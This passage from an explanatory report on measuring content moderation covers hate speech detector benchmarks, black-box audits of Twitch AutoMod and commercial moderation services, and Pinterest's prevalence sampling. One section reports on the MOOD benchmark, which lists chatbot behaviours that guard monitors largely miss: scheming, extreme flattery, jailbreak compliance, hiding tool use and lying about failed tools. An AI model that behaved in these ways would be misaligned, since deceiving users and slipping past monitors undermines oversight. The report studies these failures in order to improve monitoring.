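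The base rate also complicates comparisons between languages. The best detectors averaged 23.1% on the five European languages and 9.3% on Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. The best score for Indonesian, 11.1%, is lower than the best for German, 19.3%, but it is 37 times chance, compared with 19 times for German, because only 0.3% of Indonesian tweets are hateful. Indonesian users would face more wrongful deletions for each correct one, but that does not necessarily mean the detector is worse at recognising hate in Indonesian. The samples are also small, with just 31 hateful tweets in the one for Kenya.

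The two general language models, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23, did worse than the specialised detectors in almost every comparison. Both had only 8 billion parameters, and the prompt asked whether a post was "hateful" or "non-hateful" without defining either word. The researchers asked each model three times and used the share of "hateful" answers as the score. Only four scores were possible, so a model could not rank tweets with the same score.

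Suppose such a model called 1,000 of 20,000 tweets hateful all three times, including 120 of the 140 that really were hateful. Its average precision would be about 10%, even though it caught 86% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 4.4% of the others. The strongest models of late 2026 could do far better than these two did if given the labellers' full guidelines and a finer scale.

### Why the detectors made mistakes

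Many of the false alarms were insults. Among the 50 tweets that the best detector scored highest in each sample, 32% on average were offensive but not hateful. In English, Arabic and Portuguese, offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones at the very top of the ranking. Hateful and offensive tweets share a lot of vocabulary, and a detector that reacts to swear words will confuse them. These errors matter less under a policy that bans personal insults, because the platform would want many of these tweets flagged.

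Other false alarms came from tweets that quoted hate speech, such as one asking who had called Ukrainians "subhumans". HateCheck had already found this weakness with artificial sentences, and the HateDay sample shows that it also occurs with real tweets. Some tweets were replies that nobody could judge without the rest of the conversation. A platform has that context, so a test on isolated posts makes the platform's task look harder than it is.

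The detectors also missed hate against groups that researchers have studied less. Political groups were the target of 66% of the hate in the German sample, the highest share in any sample, but far fewer academic datasets deal with political hate. HateDay counts a tweet calling the Greens vermin as hateful, but not every hate speech policy protects political affiliation. Some of these misses may therefore come from a narrower definition of hate rather than a failure to detect hostility.

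Tonneau and colleagues checked whether detectors did better where academic datasets covered the groups that people actually attack. Across the twelve samples, the correlation between this match and average precision was 0.76. The amount of labelled data had no significant correlation with performance. This suggests that covering neglected targets would help more than collecting more of the same data. However, there are only twelve samples, and average precision also depends on the share of hateful posts in each one. India, for instance, had both a fairly close match and the highest share of hate.

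### How much would people have to review?

Since automatic deletion makes too many mistakes, Tonneau and colleagues also considered a system in which a detector selects tweets and people make the decisions. The share of all tweets that people must read is:

share to review = recall × base rate / precision

Reviewers would have to read at least 10% of all tweets to find more than 80% of the hate in most languages. On the day of the sample, 10% would have been 19,300 tweets for Kenya and 5.1 million for English. If one person can judge 1,000 tweets a day, the English tweets alone would take 5,100 reviewers. Reading 1% of tweets would find only 20% to 40% of the hate in most samples. In Turkish, reading 10% would find only about 40% of the hate.

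These estimates are optimistic in assuming that reviewers never make mistakes. They are pessimistic in other ways, because platforms have private detectors, user reports and records of each account's past behaviour, none of which the researchers could use. A platform can also review the most widely seen posts first. The researchers had no data on views, so they could estimate the share of hateful tweets reviewers would find, but not the share of people's exposure to hate this would prevent.

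### Nigerian tweets and the effect of local training

The HateDay results mix the effects of the base rate and unfamiliar content. NaijaHate separates these effects better because it trains the same model on different data and tests each version on the same random tweets.

The researchers collected 2.2 billion tweets from 2.8 million users who gave a location in Nigeria. For training, they labelled about 1,600 tweets containing selected keywords, then about 2,400 more that a detector had scored highly. For testing, they labelled 30,000 random tweets, of which 49 (0.16%) were hateful. For another test set, they ran ten detectors on 100 million tweets and labelled the 200 tweets that each detector scored highest. Half of these labelled tweets were hateful.

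The best detectors had an average precision of about 90% on the high-scoring tweets and 34% on the random ones. The chance levels were 50% and 0.16%, so this drop again largely reflects the lower base rate. XLM-T, a language model for tweets, had an average precision of 0.6% on the random tweets after training on American hate speech data and 22.5% after training on NaijaHate. Both tests used the same tweets, so the base rate can't explain this difference.

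One cause was vocabulary. A common Hausa greeting contains a word that is spelled like an antisemitic slur in English, and the model trained on American data gave tweets with this greeting very high scores. XLM-T also did poorly when the researchers trained it on an existing Nigerian dataset about hatred of Fulani herdsmen. It scored only 3.3%, partly because it missed other kinds of hate, such as misogyny. Perspective scored 4.3% and GPT-3.5, now a very old model, scored 3.1%.

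With only 49 hateful tweets, small differences mean little, but the gap between 0.6% and 22.5% is too large to be due to chance. Local training also reduced the work for reviewers. The best detector ranked 60% of the hateful tweets in the top 1% of all tweets, so reviewers could find them by reading about 9,200 tweets a day. They would have to read ten times as many to find 76%.

### Changes over time

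A sample from a single day cannot show how quickly a detector becomes outdated. To measure that, a researcher would train a detector on one period and test it on random samples from later months, with the same labelling guidelines throughout. Performance might fall simply because the later posts were harder, so each month also needs a retrained detector for comparison:

cost of ageing = recall of the retrained detector − recall of the old detector

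Both detectors would need the same false alarm rate on the same month's posts. The guidelines have to stay fixed because, if the definition of hate were revised, the rules would change as well as the posts.

The main obstacle to using random samples is that violations are rare. If 0.7% of posts are hateful, a sample of 20,000 contains about 140, and a recall estimate of 50% has a margin of error of eight points. To detect a five-point fall in recall between two months, a researcher would need roughly 770 hateful posts from each month, which means labelling about 110,000 posts a month. Selecting posts by keyword would reduce the labelling, but it would miss any slang not on the list, which is the change the test is meant to measure.

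### Harms that the training left out

Researchers can imitate the arrival of a new kind of harm by leaving a known one out of the training data. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) did this in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, which introduces MOOD, a benchmark of chatbot conversations. Outsiders don't know everything that commercial guard models were trained on, so the researchers trained their own on 85,164 conversations that excluded seven kinds of bad behaviour. They set the threshold so that each model flagged 1% of harmless conversations similar to those in training. The table gives the recall of a 9-billion-parameter guard model.

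| Behaviour of the chatbot | Recall |
|---|---|
| Harms similar to those in training | 90.8% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% |
| Extreme flattery and agreement | 49.9% |
| Complying with jailbreaks | 46.3% |
| Scheming | 37.1% |
| Hiding its use of software tools | 2.8% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% |
| Writing insecure code | 0.0% |

The published average of 38.8% includes the familiar harms in the top row. The average for the seven unfamiliar behaviours alone is 31.3%. The researchers deliberately made the training data narrow, so these figures aren't estimates for commercial guard models, but they show that 91% recall on familiar harms can be a poor guide to recall on unfamiliar ones. Several of the failures also involve more than a change in content. The training data treated the use of software tools as harmless, so the guard model had no way to learn that lying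 about them was a violation.

To catch more of these cases, Feng and colleagues added two detectors that flag conversations unlike the training data. One measures how low a probability a language model assigns to the text, and the other measures how far the guard model's internal activations are from their usual range. With both added, average recall on the seven unfamiliar behaviours rose to 39.2%. The *MOOD Bench Leaderboard* lists a slightly different average of about 40%, both with the activation detector alone and with both detectors.

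Unfamiliar conversations are often harmless, though. When the researchers translated harmless conversations into Swahili, the guard model with the activation detector flagged 98.4% of them. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the detector's reference data cut this to 7.6%. The 1% false alarm rate applied only to familiar conversations. Without those examples, if 2% of a service's harmless conversations were in Swahili, its overall false alarm rate would almost triple. The guard model alone flagged none of the Swahili conversations, but the researchers did not test it on harmful ones, so it might have been unable to judge the language.

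More varied training did not reliably solve the problem. The researchers trained guard models on six of the seven unfamiliar behaviours at a time and tested them on the one left out. On hidden tool use and scheming, these models caught many more cases than separate models had caught between them. On most of the other behaviours, the combined training made little difference.

### Specialist subjects and other languages

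Guard models can also miss a harmful request because it uses specialist terms. *ExpGuard* tests them with 2,275 items built around technical vocabulary from finance, medicine and law. One example asks for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset valuations. A haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so the user may be trying to mislead investors.

| System | F1 on specialist prompts |
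|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.3% |
| OpenAI's moderation classifier | 0.5% |
| Azure Content Safety | 14.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 71.1% |
| WildGuard | 84.4% |
| ExpGuard | 93.3% |

Perspective was built to find toxic comments, and a polite request for help with fraud is not toxic, so the scores near zero are not evidence that it fails at its own task. A company that wanted to prevent fraud would need a different tool.

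The ExpGuard model has an advantage because its developers created its training data and the test by the same process. When they left out the specialist training data, the model's F1 fell from 93.3% to 85.3%, about the same as WildGuard's. The specialist data therefore added about eight points on questions of this type, and may add less on questions that real customers ask. Some labels are also debatable. The developers' examples of harmful prompts include one about arbitrage betting, which they acknowledge is not always illegal. People with banking experience checked the finance labels, but no doctors or lawyers checked the others.

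Tests in languages other than English often start from English material. Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, reviewed 37 benchmarks, 27 on safety and ten on general language ability. Eight were written entirely by native speakers, and another 25 combined native, translated and machine-generated text. Seven of the 27 safety benchmarks focused on languages with few digital resources, compared with nine of the ten ability benchmarks. So the expertise to write native tests exists, but safety researchers have used it less.

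A translated test can show whether a detector recognises an English threat in Bengali, but not whether it recognises insults that no English speaker would think of, such as the caste-based abuse that HateDay found only in India. Mustafa and Wu also criticise benchmarks that publish a single average across languages, because a good score in French can hide a bad one in Swahili.

The paper scored each benchmark from 0 to 2 on nine qualities, including native data and attention to dialects. When the second author independently rescored a sample, the scores matched only 51% of the time. The counts of languages and data sources are therefore more reliable than the quality scores.

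### When the policy changes

Rewriting a generative moderator's policy only works if the model follows the new text. To test this, researchers give a model the same content under two policies that require different verdicts. A model that ignores the policy never gets both verdicts right, and one that guesses at random gets both right 25% of the time.

*Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* tested whether GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two open models change their verdicts when the criterion changes. One criterion prohibits strongly offensive wording, another prohibits harmful intent, and a third prohibits usable instructions for causing harm. A user who asks how to get away with murder shows harmful intent but gives no instructions, so a model should flag the question under the second criterion but not the third. Llama 3.1 70B flagged it under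 both.

On real chatbot conversations from ToxicChat, the four models got both verdicts right in only 6% to 17% of cases where the criteria for intent and instructions disagreed. They did better on an OpenAI dataset, where GPT-5.2 got 53% right. They were also better at separating offensive wording from harmful intent, and GPT-5.2 got 74% of such pairs right on online comments. The models therefore respond to the criterion, but they have trouble judging harmful intent separately from dangerous information.

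Some of these errors may be in the labels. GPT-4.1 scored each text on six features, such as how specific its instructions were, and fixed rules turned the scores into labels. Five people then labelled 200 examples without seeing the results. Their majority verdict matched the labels 84% of the time for intent and 98% for instructions. That level of error could not by itself push a good model down to 6%. However, all four models, despite very different sizes, were 63% or 64% accurate on instructions in ToxicChat, so that dataset's labels may be worse than the sample suggests.

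*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar test to 265 images, using policies for settings such as medical education, journalism and a strict family service. Three models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it contained nudity or a medical context, and written rules determined the label from those facts. The last column gives the average share of policy pairs on which both verdicts were right.

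| Model | F1 | Both verdicts right |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6% | 1.6% |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2% | 3.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6% | 50.6% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9% | 72.1% |

GuardReasoner had a slightly higher F1 than GPT-5.4 but almost never changed its verdict correctly. People judged 89% of single items correctly. If their errors were independent, they would get both items right in about 79% of pairs.

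Much of PolicyShiftGuard-7B's result comes from training on matched pairs, in which one policy allows an image and another prohibits it. Before this training, the underlying model got 4.8% of pairs right. The improvement carried over to policies left out of training, where PolicyShiftGuard-7B got 70% of pairs right and Gemini got 56%. But Gemini was more accurate on individual items under these new policies, at 78% against 70%. A platform with an unusual policy should therefore test both models before choosing the specialised one.

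Dong, She and colleagues (2026), in *GMP*, used text and more realistic rules. They wrote four policies, one each for comments on a news livestream, chat during a video game tournament, shopping reviews and discussions among programmers. Each policy permits everything it does not explicitly ban. The game chat policy, for example, allows ordinary insults but not insults about gender. The researchers then tested more than 20 language models on 2,000 texts under all four policies.

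GPT-4.1's precision was 0.72 on shopping reviews but 0.51 on the game chat. Dong and colleagues suggest that models react to how toxic a text sounds, even when the policy permits it. This is plausible, but precision alone is poor evidence for it. The shopping policy bans all insults, so the data contain well over twice as many violations of it as of the game chat policy. That difference would lower precision on the game chat even if recall and the false alarm rate stayed the same. The false alarm rate on permitted insults would test the explanation more directly.

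The study also tried some simple remedies. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised average F1 by only 0.03 across six models. Letting a model reason before answering raised DeepSeek-V3.1's F1 on the changing rules from 0.60 to 0.65 but lowered GLM-4.5's from 0.57 to 0.55. The researchers excluded OpenAI's general model gpt-oss-20b because it returned no usable answer for about 94% of the texts under three of the four policies. In a live moderation system, that would be a failure because the texts would still need a decision.

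Together, these studies suggest that generative moderators sometimes follow new written rules and otherwise apply a general notion of harm. Newer and larger models tend to adapt better, but the studies did not test the strongest models of late 2026. Permissive rules seem especially difficult because the model must leave up content it was trained to treat as unsafe.

An ordinary accuracy score can hide a moderator's failure to apply a policy change. Suppose a platform edits its policy, and the edit changes the correct label for 200 of 10,000 posts. A moderator that was right 95% of the time under the old policy, and keeps applying it, would still be right 93.2% of the time under the new one, but would get 190 of those 200 posts wrong. After an edit, the policy team therefore needs one score for posts whose correct label has changed and another for similar posts whose label has not.

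## Audits of deployed systems by outsiders

The operator of a moderation system chooses a threshold for its model, often adds a list of banned words, and rarely publishes either. Outsiders can still test the whole system with a *black-box audit*. They send it messages that people have already labelled, record which ones it blocks, and compare the results across target groups, languages or providers.

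### Hate speech in an empty Twitch channel

Twitch is a live-streaming site where viewers comment in a chat. Streamers can switch on AutoMod, a tool that holds suspicious messages until the streamer or a moderator allows or rejects them. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) tested AutoMod with more than 107,000 comments from four academic data sets.

To avoid exposing viewers to hate speech, the researchers sent the comments to channels that only they could see. One automated account posted the comments, another recorded those that appeared in the chat, and a third received AutoMod's notices of which comments it had held and why. Some comments appeared in neither the chat nor the notices. Most of these contained slurs, so Twitch had probably blocked them with a word list before they reached AutoMod. The results count them as blocked. The table gives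 the results with AutoMod's hate speech filters at their strictest setting.

| Data set | Hateful comments blocked | Harmless comments blocked |
|---|---|---|
| SBIC (real social media posts) | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate (written to fool classifiers) | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen (machine-generated, mostly implicit hate) | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus (real tweets) | 6% | 3% |
| All | 22% | 16% |

Twitch let through 78% of the hateful comments. On DynaHate, it blocked hateful and harmless comments at the same rate, which is no better than chance. Without DynaHate, which accounts for about four fifths of the false alarms, Twitch would have caught about 9% of the hateful comments and blocked about 5% of the harmless ones. A few of the false alarms may have been correct blocks, because the researchers counted an SBIC post as hateful only if every annotator found it offensive. The "harmless" posts therefore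 include some that most annotators found offensive.

AutoMod seems to react mainly to particular words. The researchers took 110 hateful comments that it had missed, none of which contained a slur, and replaced the targeted group's name with a slur. AutoMod then blocked all 110. The researchers also had GPT-4o write supportive or educational sentences around 20 sensitive phrases, such as one saying that all LGBTQ people should live freely. AutoMod blocked 98.5% of these at its strictest setting and 89.5% at a middle one, although Twitch's guidelines allow sensitive words when the intent is clearly empowering. The 20 phrases were chosen for their sensitivity, so AutoMod probably blocks a much smaller share of supportive messages in general.

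Moving AutoMod from its lowest active level to its highest hardly improved its detection of implicit hate, raising recall on the Implicit Hate Corpus from 5.3% to 6.4%. Shukla and colleagues gave Twitch's guidelines to seven open language models, which caught 72% to 86% of the hateful comments in a balanced sample, compared with 24% for AutoMod. The models' F1 scores imply that they also flagged roughly a fifth to a third of the harmless comments, compared with about 17% for AutoMod. Large models are also harder to use in live chat because moderation there has to be almost immediate.

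Twitch repeatedly banned the accounts that sent the comments, so the researchers had to create about 30. They suspect that Twitch's anti-fraud measures caused the bans. Whatever the reason, a real user who posted this much hate might also lose their account, and recall for single messages does not measure that protection.

### Error rates by target group

Many smaller sites buy moderation from a technology company instead of building their own. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five such services between March and August 2024. The table compares the services' errors on Civil Comments, which contains mostly explicit abuse, and SBIC, where much of the hate is implied.

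| Service | False alarms, Civil Comments | Misses, Civil Comments | False alarms, SBIC | Misses, SBIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

Every service missed more of the implied hate. Perspective's low false alarm rate on Civil Comments may partly reflect familiarity with the data, because Jigsaw, which develops Perspective, also published that data set.

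To compare target groups, the researchers calculated ROC AUC on test sets in which half the items concerned one group and the other half came from the whole data set. These are the results for ToxiGen, where 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Service | Women | Black people | LGBTQIA+ people | Jewish people | Muslims | Disabled people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
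| Google | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Microsoft | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| OpenAI | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Perspective | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

Google flagged 385 of the 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people. Only 200 of the 400 were hateful, so it must have flagged at least 185 harmless ones. Hartmann and colleagues call this severe over-moderation, but the way they combined Google's scores may partly explain it. Google's service also labels topics, and the researchers list "Religion & belief", "Health" and "Finance" among its hate speech categories. For each data set, they chose the categories that seemed to fit and took the highest score. If they included religion and health, a harmless sentence about Jewish or disabled people could count as a false alarm because Google had recognised its topic. The words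 that contributed most to Google's false alarms include "mormon", "hindu" and "tax", which fits this explanation.

A word-swapping test gives better evidence of bias because it does not depend on the labels. The researchers replaced words for marginalised groups with words for dominant ones, for example "gay" with "straight", and left the rest of each sentence unchanged. Sentences with words such as "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than their counterparts. The test found little bias against Asian or Latino people. It also found no large bias against Muslims in Google's system, which puzzled the researchers after the system's earlier results. But this test replaced "Muslim" with "Christian", and a score for religious content would be high for both.

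Most of these services also let the customer choose the threshold. On ToxiGen, Perspective missed 75% of the hateful sentences and flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones, but its ROC AUC was 0.83, so a lower threshold would have caught many more hateful sentences. The miss rates therefore partly reflect the auditors' choice of threshold. The false alarm rates also depend on how the sentences were labeled. When two of the researchers reread a sample of the errors, they judged 2% to 13% of each service's apparent false alarms to be hateful.

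### The same sentences, seven systems

In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared how seven systems score identical sentences: OpenAI's and Mistral's moderation services, Perspective, and four general language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3). They generated hateful sentences by combining the names of 125 groups with hateful phrases and, in most cases, a call to act against the group. Including positive and neutral sentences, the test had about 1.3 million.

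On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. For 98 of the 125 groups, the standard deviation of the seven systems' average scores was above 0.2. Scores varied least between systems for sentences containing some of the worst slurs. They also varied less for hate based on race, gender and sexual orientation than for hate based on education or interests, which many hate speech policies do not cover.

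Two services can score a sentence differently and still make the same decision about it. Fasching and Lelkes inferred that OpenAI's service flags anything scoring above about 0.40 and Mistral's anything above 0.629. Hateful sentences about Christians averaged 0.81 on OpenAI's service and 0.97 on Mistral's, both well above the thresholds, so the two services probably agreed on most of them. Hateful sentences about "woke people" averaged 0.94 on Mistral's service but only 0.42 on OpenAI's, close to its threshold, so the services probably often disagreed on them. A platform choosing between two services would learn more from how often their decisions differed than from the gap between their scores.

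Some of the disagreement is about what the rule should be. Mistral's service scored positive sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored them at 0.03. The study treats high scores on such sentences as false positives, but a platform that bans praise for hate groups would want them flagged. When a sentence called people great but referred to them by an anti-Black slur, Claude scored it between 0.86 and 1.00, and OpenAI's service scored it between 0.02 and 0.14. The general models were asked to rate hate speech without being given a definition, and they might have agreed more if the prompt had included a platform's written policy.

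### Chatbots across languages and countries

Chatbots can also moderate by refusing or evading a question. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues tested how 15 models responded to sensitive prompts in 13 languages (*There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, NDSS security conference, February 2026). They reached the online models through connections in 12 countries and collected more than 700,000 replies. They used other language models to sort the replies into hard moderation (a refusal), soft moderation (such as an evasive answer or long disclaimers) and no moderation.

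The chatbots moderated 33.8% of the Zulu prompts, 27.6% of the German ones and 22.4% of the Portuguese ones. But they refused outright more often in German (13.3%) than in Zulu (about 9%). Zulu's higher total comes from soft moderation, which includes requests for clarification, so a chatbot that had trouble with Zulu would seem to moderate it more. Soft moderation can also include a reply that disagrees with a hateful statement. In one example, a user calls gay people a burden on society, and the chatbot replies with strong disagreement and an explanation. Most people would call that an answer, so the totals overstate how much the chatbots withheld.

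The differences between countries are harder to interpret. Russia had the highest rate, 33.0% compared with an average of 29.8%, but only three of the eight online models were available there. These included Claude 3.5 Haiku, which moderated more than any other model in the study, but not GPT-4.1, which moderated the least. Russia's higher rate may simply reflect which models were available.

Comparing the same model in several countries avoids this problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated over 50% of the prompts about German politics when the connection came from India, about 35% from Germany and about 29% from Brazil. This was one of the most variable cases in the study. The comparison used at most 20 prompts per country before translation, half of them drawn at random, and the researchers did not repeat prompts to measure how much the replies varied by chance.

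The choice of model made a much bigger difference. Claude 3.5 Haiku moderated 54.4% of the prompts about sexuality in Germany, and GPT-4.1 moderated 6.9%. On prompts about religion in China, the rate was 41.4% for DeepSeek's online service and 1.7% for GPT-4o-mini, which was not available in China.

### What happens to real posts

A black-box audit tests what a user or customer actually gets. A benchmark of the model behind AutoMod would not have included Twitch's word list, or revealed that the strictness levels barely differ. But test messages cannot show how common violations are, what human reviewers decide, how an account's history affects its treatment, or whether fewer people come to harm. Errors in the academic labels also carry over into the results. The Twitch audit and the audit of commercial services both found that systems miss implied hate and block harmless mentions of minorities,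 but both used SBIC and ToxiGen, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used different datasets.

Outsiders can learn something about how well a moderation system works by following real posts. This is unusually easy on Bluesky, which publishes its moderation decisions as they happen. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) collected 10.6 million labels that Bluesky had applied to posts in 2025, and checked 1,000 labelled posts and 1,000 random ones by hand. Precision was 83.7% on the labelled posts, and recall was 22.2% on the random ones. The recall figure is rough. If the random sample contained 36 harmful posts, for example, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 12% to 38%.

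The public record also shows that Bluesky's median delay in applying a label was 7.1 seconds for "porn" and 8.4 days for "rude". Singh and colleagues take the short delays as a sign of automation and the long ones as a sign of human review, which matches what Bluesky itself says. Some of the delay could also be time before a user reported the post. Either way, a label applied after eight days probably comes too late for most people who read a rude reply.

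In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) used tweets from the same day in September 2022 that HateDay was drawn from. They had people label 540,000 of these tweets under Twitter's hate speech policy, then checked five months later which were still online. On average, 0.29% of the tweets were hateful, and 20.4% of the hateful ones were no longer online.

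Even that 20.4% overstates enforcement, since users also delete their own tweets. Account suspensions, which are clearly Twitter's doing, removed just 8.6% of the hateful tweets. Hateful tweets were only about 2.6 percentage points more likely to disappear than other tweets, a difference that could be due to chance, while scams were 29 points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets.

Twitter also did not seem to focus on the tweets that could do the most damage. Hateful tweets were no more likely to disappear if they expressed violent hate or drew more engagement in their first ten minutes. Tonneau and colleagues again had no data on views, so they checked the engagement data for signs that Twitter had left hateful tweets online but shown them to fewer people. They found no such signs for violent hate.

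## Continuous measurement inside platforms

Tonneau and colleagues could count the hateful tweets that stayed online, but only Twitter knew how many people had seen them. Large platforms log views of posts, so their staff can estimate how much violating content users see. Some now make this estimate every day.

### Why platforms sample views

Counts of enforcement actions are easy to publish but hard to interpret. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* gives 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, and Anthropic reported 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. An increase like that could come from more misuse, better detection, a stricter policy or a wave of fake sign-ups. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2024) makes the same point about counts of removed hate speech.

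User reports are an incomplete measure of harmful content because many people never report anything, some were looking for the content they found and so may not report it, and rare harms produce too few reports to track from week to week. On Pinterest, a site for saving and sharing images and videos, the prevalence of policy-violating content correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports, according to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026).

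Prevalence avoids both problems because it starts from a sample of everything that users saw:

prevalence = Σ (views × violating) / Σ views

The sums run over all items, and "violating" is 1 for an item that breaks the policy and 0 for any other. A post with a million views therefore counts a million times as much as a post with one. Facebook (2019) lists four reasons why people see violating content: the company detects the content too late, the content waits too long for review, a reviewer wrongly leaves it up, or nobody detects it. A sample of views includes all four. Google's *Transparency Report* explains that YouTube uses the same approach for its "violative view rate", sending a sample of viewed videos to reviewers.

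For very rare harms, a sample may contain no violations. According to Meta's *Prevalence*, the company then publishes only an upper limit, such as 0.04% of views. If reviewers checked 7,500 random views and found no violations, the 95% upper limit would be about 0.04% (roughly 3/7,500). The true figure could be just below that or a hundred times smaller, so a platform could not use the limit to tell whether a new classifier had halved the problem.

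### Pinterest's daily pipeline

Pinterest has run the system that Dobi and colleagues describe every day for over a year, for several policies. Each run starts with all the Pins that had at least one view that day. Pinterest's enforcement models have already given most of them a risk score, and a Pin without a score gets the day's median. The system then calculates a sampling weight for each Pin:

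weight = views^ν × (score^γ + ε)

In production, ν and γ are both 1, so the weight is roughly views times risk score. The tiny constant ε gives even a Pin with a score near zero some chance of selection.

To draw the sample, the system picks a random number U between 0 and 1 for each Pin, computes −log(U)/weight, and keeps the Pins with the smallest results. A heavily weighted Pin is more likely to get a small result. This takes one pass through the data and very little memory. In the published configurations, the system selects between 10,000 and 100,000 Pins a day for each policy.

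A language model that can read images and text then labels each Pin. Its prompt contains the policy, and Pinterest's policy specialists review the prompt before use. The model returns a label, a short reason and a confidence level. Dobi and colleagues report that this costs less than a tenth as much as human review, which makes daily measurement affordable. The system also stores how many of each Pin's views came from each country and each part of the site, so Pinterest can use one sample for many breakdowns.

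The risk score affects which Pins the system samples but never how it labels them. If Pinterest instead counted the views of Pins above its enforcement threshold, it could lower its measured prevalence just by raising the threshold.

Oversampling risky Pins makes the raw share of violations in the sample much too high. The system corrects this by dividing each Pin's contribution by the probability of drawing it:

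estimate = Σ (views × violating / draw probability) / Σ (views / draw probability)

Since the draw probability is proportional to views times score, the views cancel out, and each sampled Pin counts in proportion to 1/score.

Suppose a site gets a million views in a day. Pins with a risk score of 0.99 get 10,000 of them, and 20% of those views are of violating content. Pins with a score of 0.01 get the other 990,000, of which 0.1% are violating. That makes 2,000 + 990 = 2,990 violating views, a prevalence of 0.299%. If the sample is weighted by views times risk score, the two groups have equal total weights (10,000 × 0.99 = 990,000 × 0.01), so a sample of 2,000 Pins would contain about 1,000 from each.

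| | Score 0.99 | Score 0.01 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pins sampled | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Violating Pins | 200 | 1 | 201 |
| Weight of each Pin (1/score) | 1.01 | 100 | |
| All Pins, reweighted | 1,010 | 100,000 | 101,010 |
| Violating Pins, reweighted | 202 | 100 | 302 |

The raw share is 201 of 2,000, or 10%, about 34 times too high. The reweighted share is 302 of 101,010, or 0.299%, which is correct.

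Finding more violations does not necessarily make the estimate much more precise. In this example, sampling by views alone would have found about six violations instead of 201, but the margin of error would have been 0.24 percentage points instead of 0.20. The one low-scoring violation in the sample contributes a third of the estimate. If the sample had included two, the estimate would have been 0.40%.

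Dobi and colleagues found the same pattern. In production, using risk scores increased the share of violating Pins in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. In a simulation with invented data, raising γ from 0 to 1 almost quadrupled that share and narrowed the confidence interval by 46%. With γ at 4, a fifth of the sample was violating, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with γ at 1, because a few Pins with very low draw probabilities dominated the estimate. Outdated risk scores also reduced precision without adding bias. When the researchers badly degraded the scores, the interval widened by 63%, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value.

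Every estimate comes with a 95% confidence interval. To detect changes, Pinterest compares seven-day averages and alerts an on-call employee when the shift exceeds the smallest change the sample can reliably detect. In the published configurations, that threshold is 5% to 6.5% of the usual level. Detecting a 5% change takes roughly 900 violating Pins a day, if all have similar weights and errors on different days are unrelated. Dobi and colleagues treat this figure as a best case because errors on different days are often related.

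After an alert, the system labels the same Pins again, and specialists check the violations that most affect the estimate. This can expose false alarms, but it would not reveal that the labelling model had begun to miss violations, because the model would have labelled those Pins harmless.

### When the labelling model is wrong

The confidence interval covers the luck of the draw but not mistakes in the labels. If θ is the true prevalence, r the labelling model's recall and f its false alarm rate, then:

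measured prevalence = r·θ + f·(1 − θ)

The table uses an assumed recall of 90% and an assumed false alarm rate of 0.1%, which would be an excellent result on any of the test sets discussed so far.

| True prevalence | Measured prevalence | Measured / true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.11% | 10.9 |
| 0.1% | 0.19% | 1.9 |
| 1% | 1.00% | 1.0 |
| 5% | 4.60% | 0.9 |

When true prevalence is 0.1%, correctly labelled violations contribute 0.09 percentage points and false alarms contribute 0.10, so the measured figure is 0.19%, nearly double the true one. A model with 50% recall would produce a closer estimate, 0.15%, because its misses would offset some of its false alarms. This is why Pinterest adjusts its prompts to minimise false alarms while keeping recall above a set level.

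Label errors can also distort trends. If true prevalence fell by half, from 0.1% to 0.05%, measured prevalence would fall by only 24%. If an update to the labelling model raised its false alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.15%, measured prevalence would rise by 26% even though users were seeing no more violations than before. That rise is several times the change that triggers Pinterest's alerts.

Companies that run chatbots have the same problem. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. It warns that small differences in measurement can change such figures significantly, and that detecting enough of these conversations means accepting some false positives.

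If r and f are known, solving the formula for θ removes the bias:

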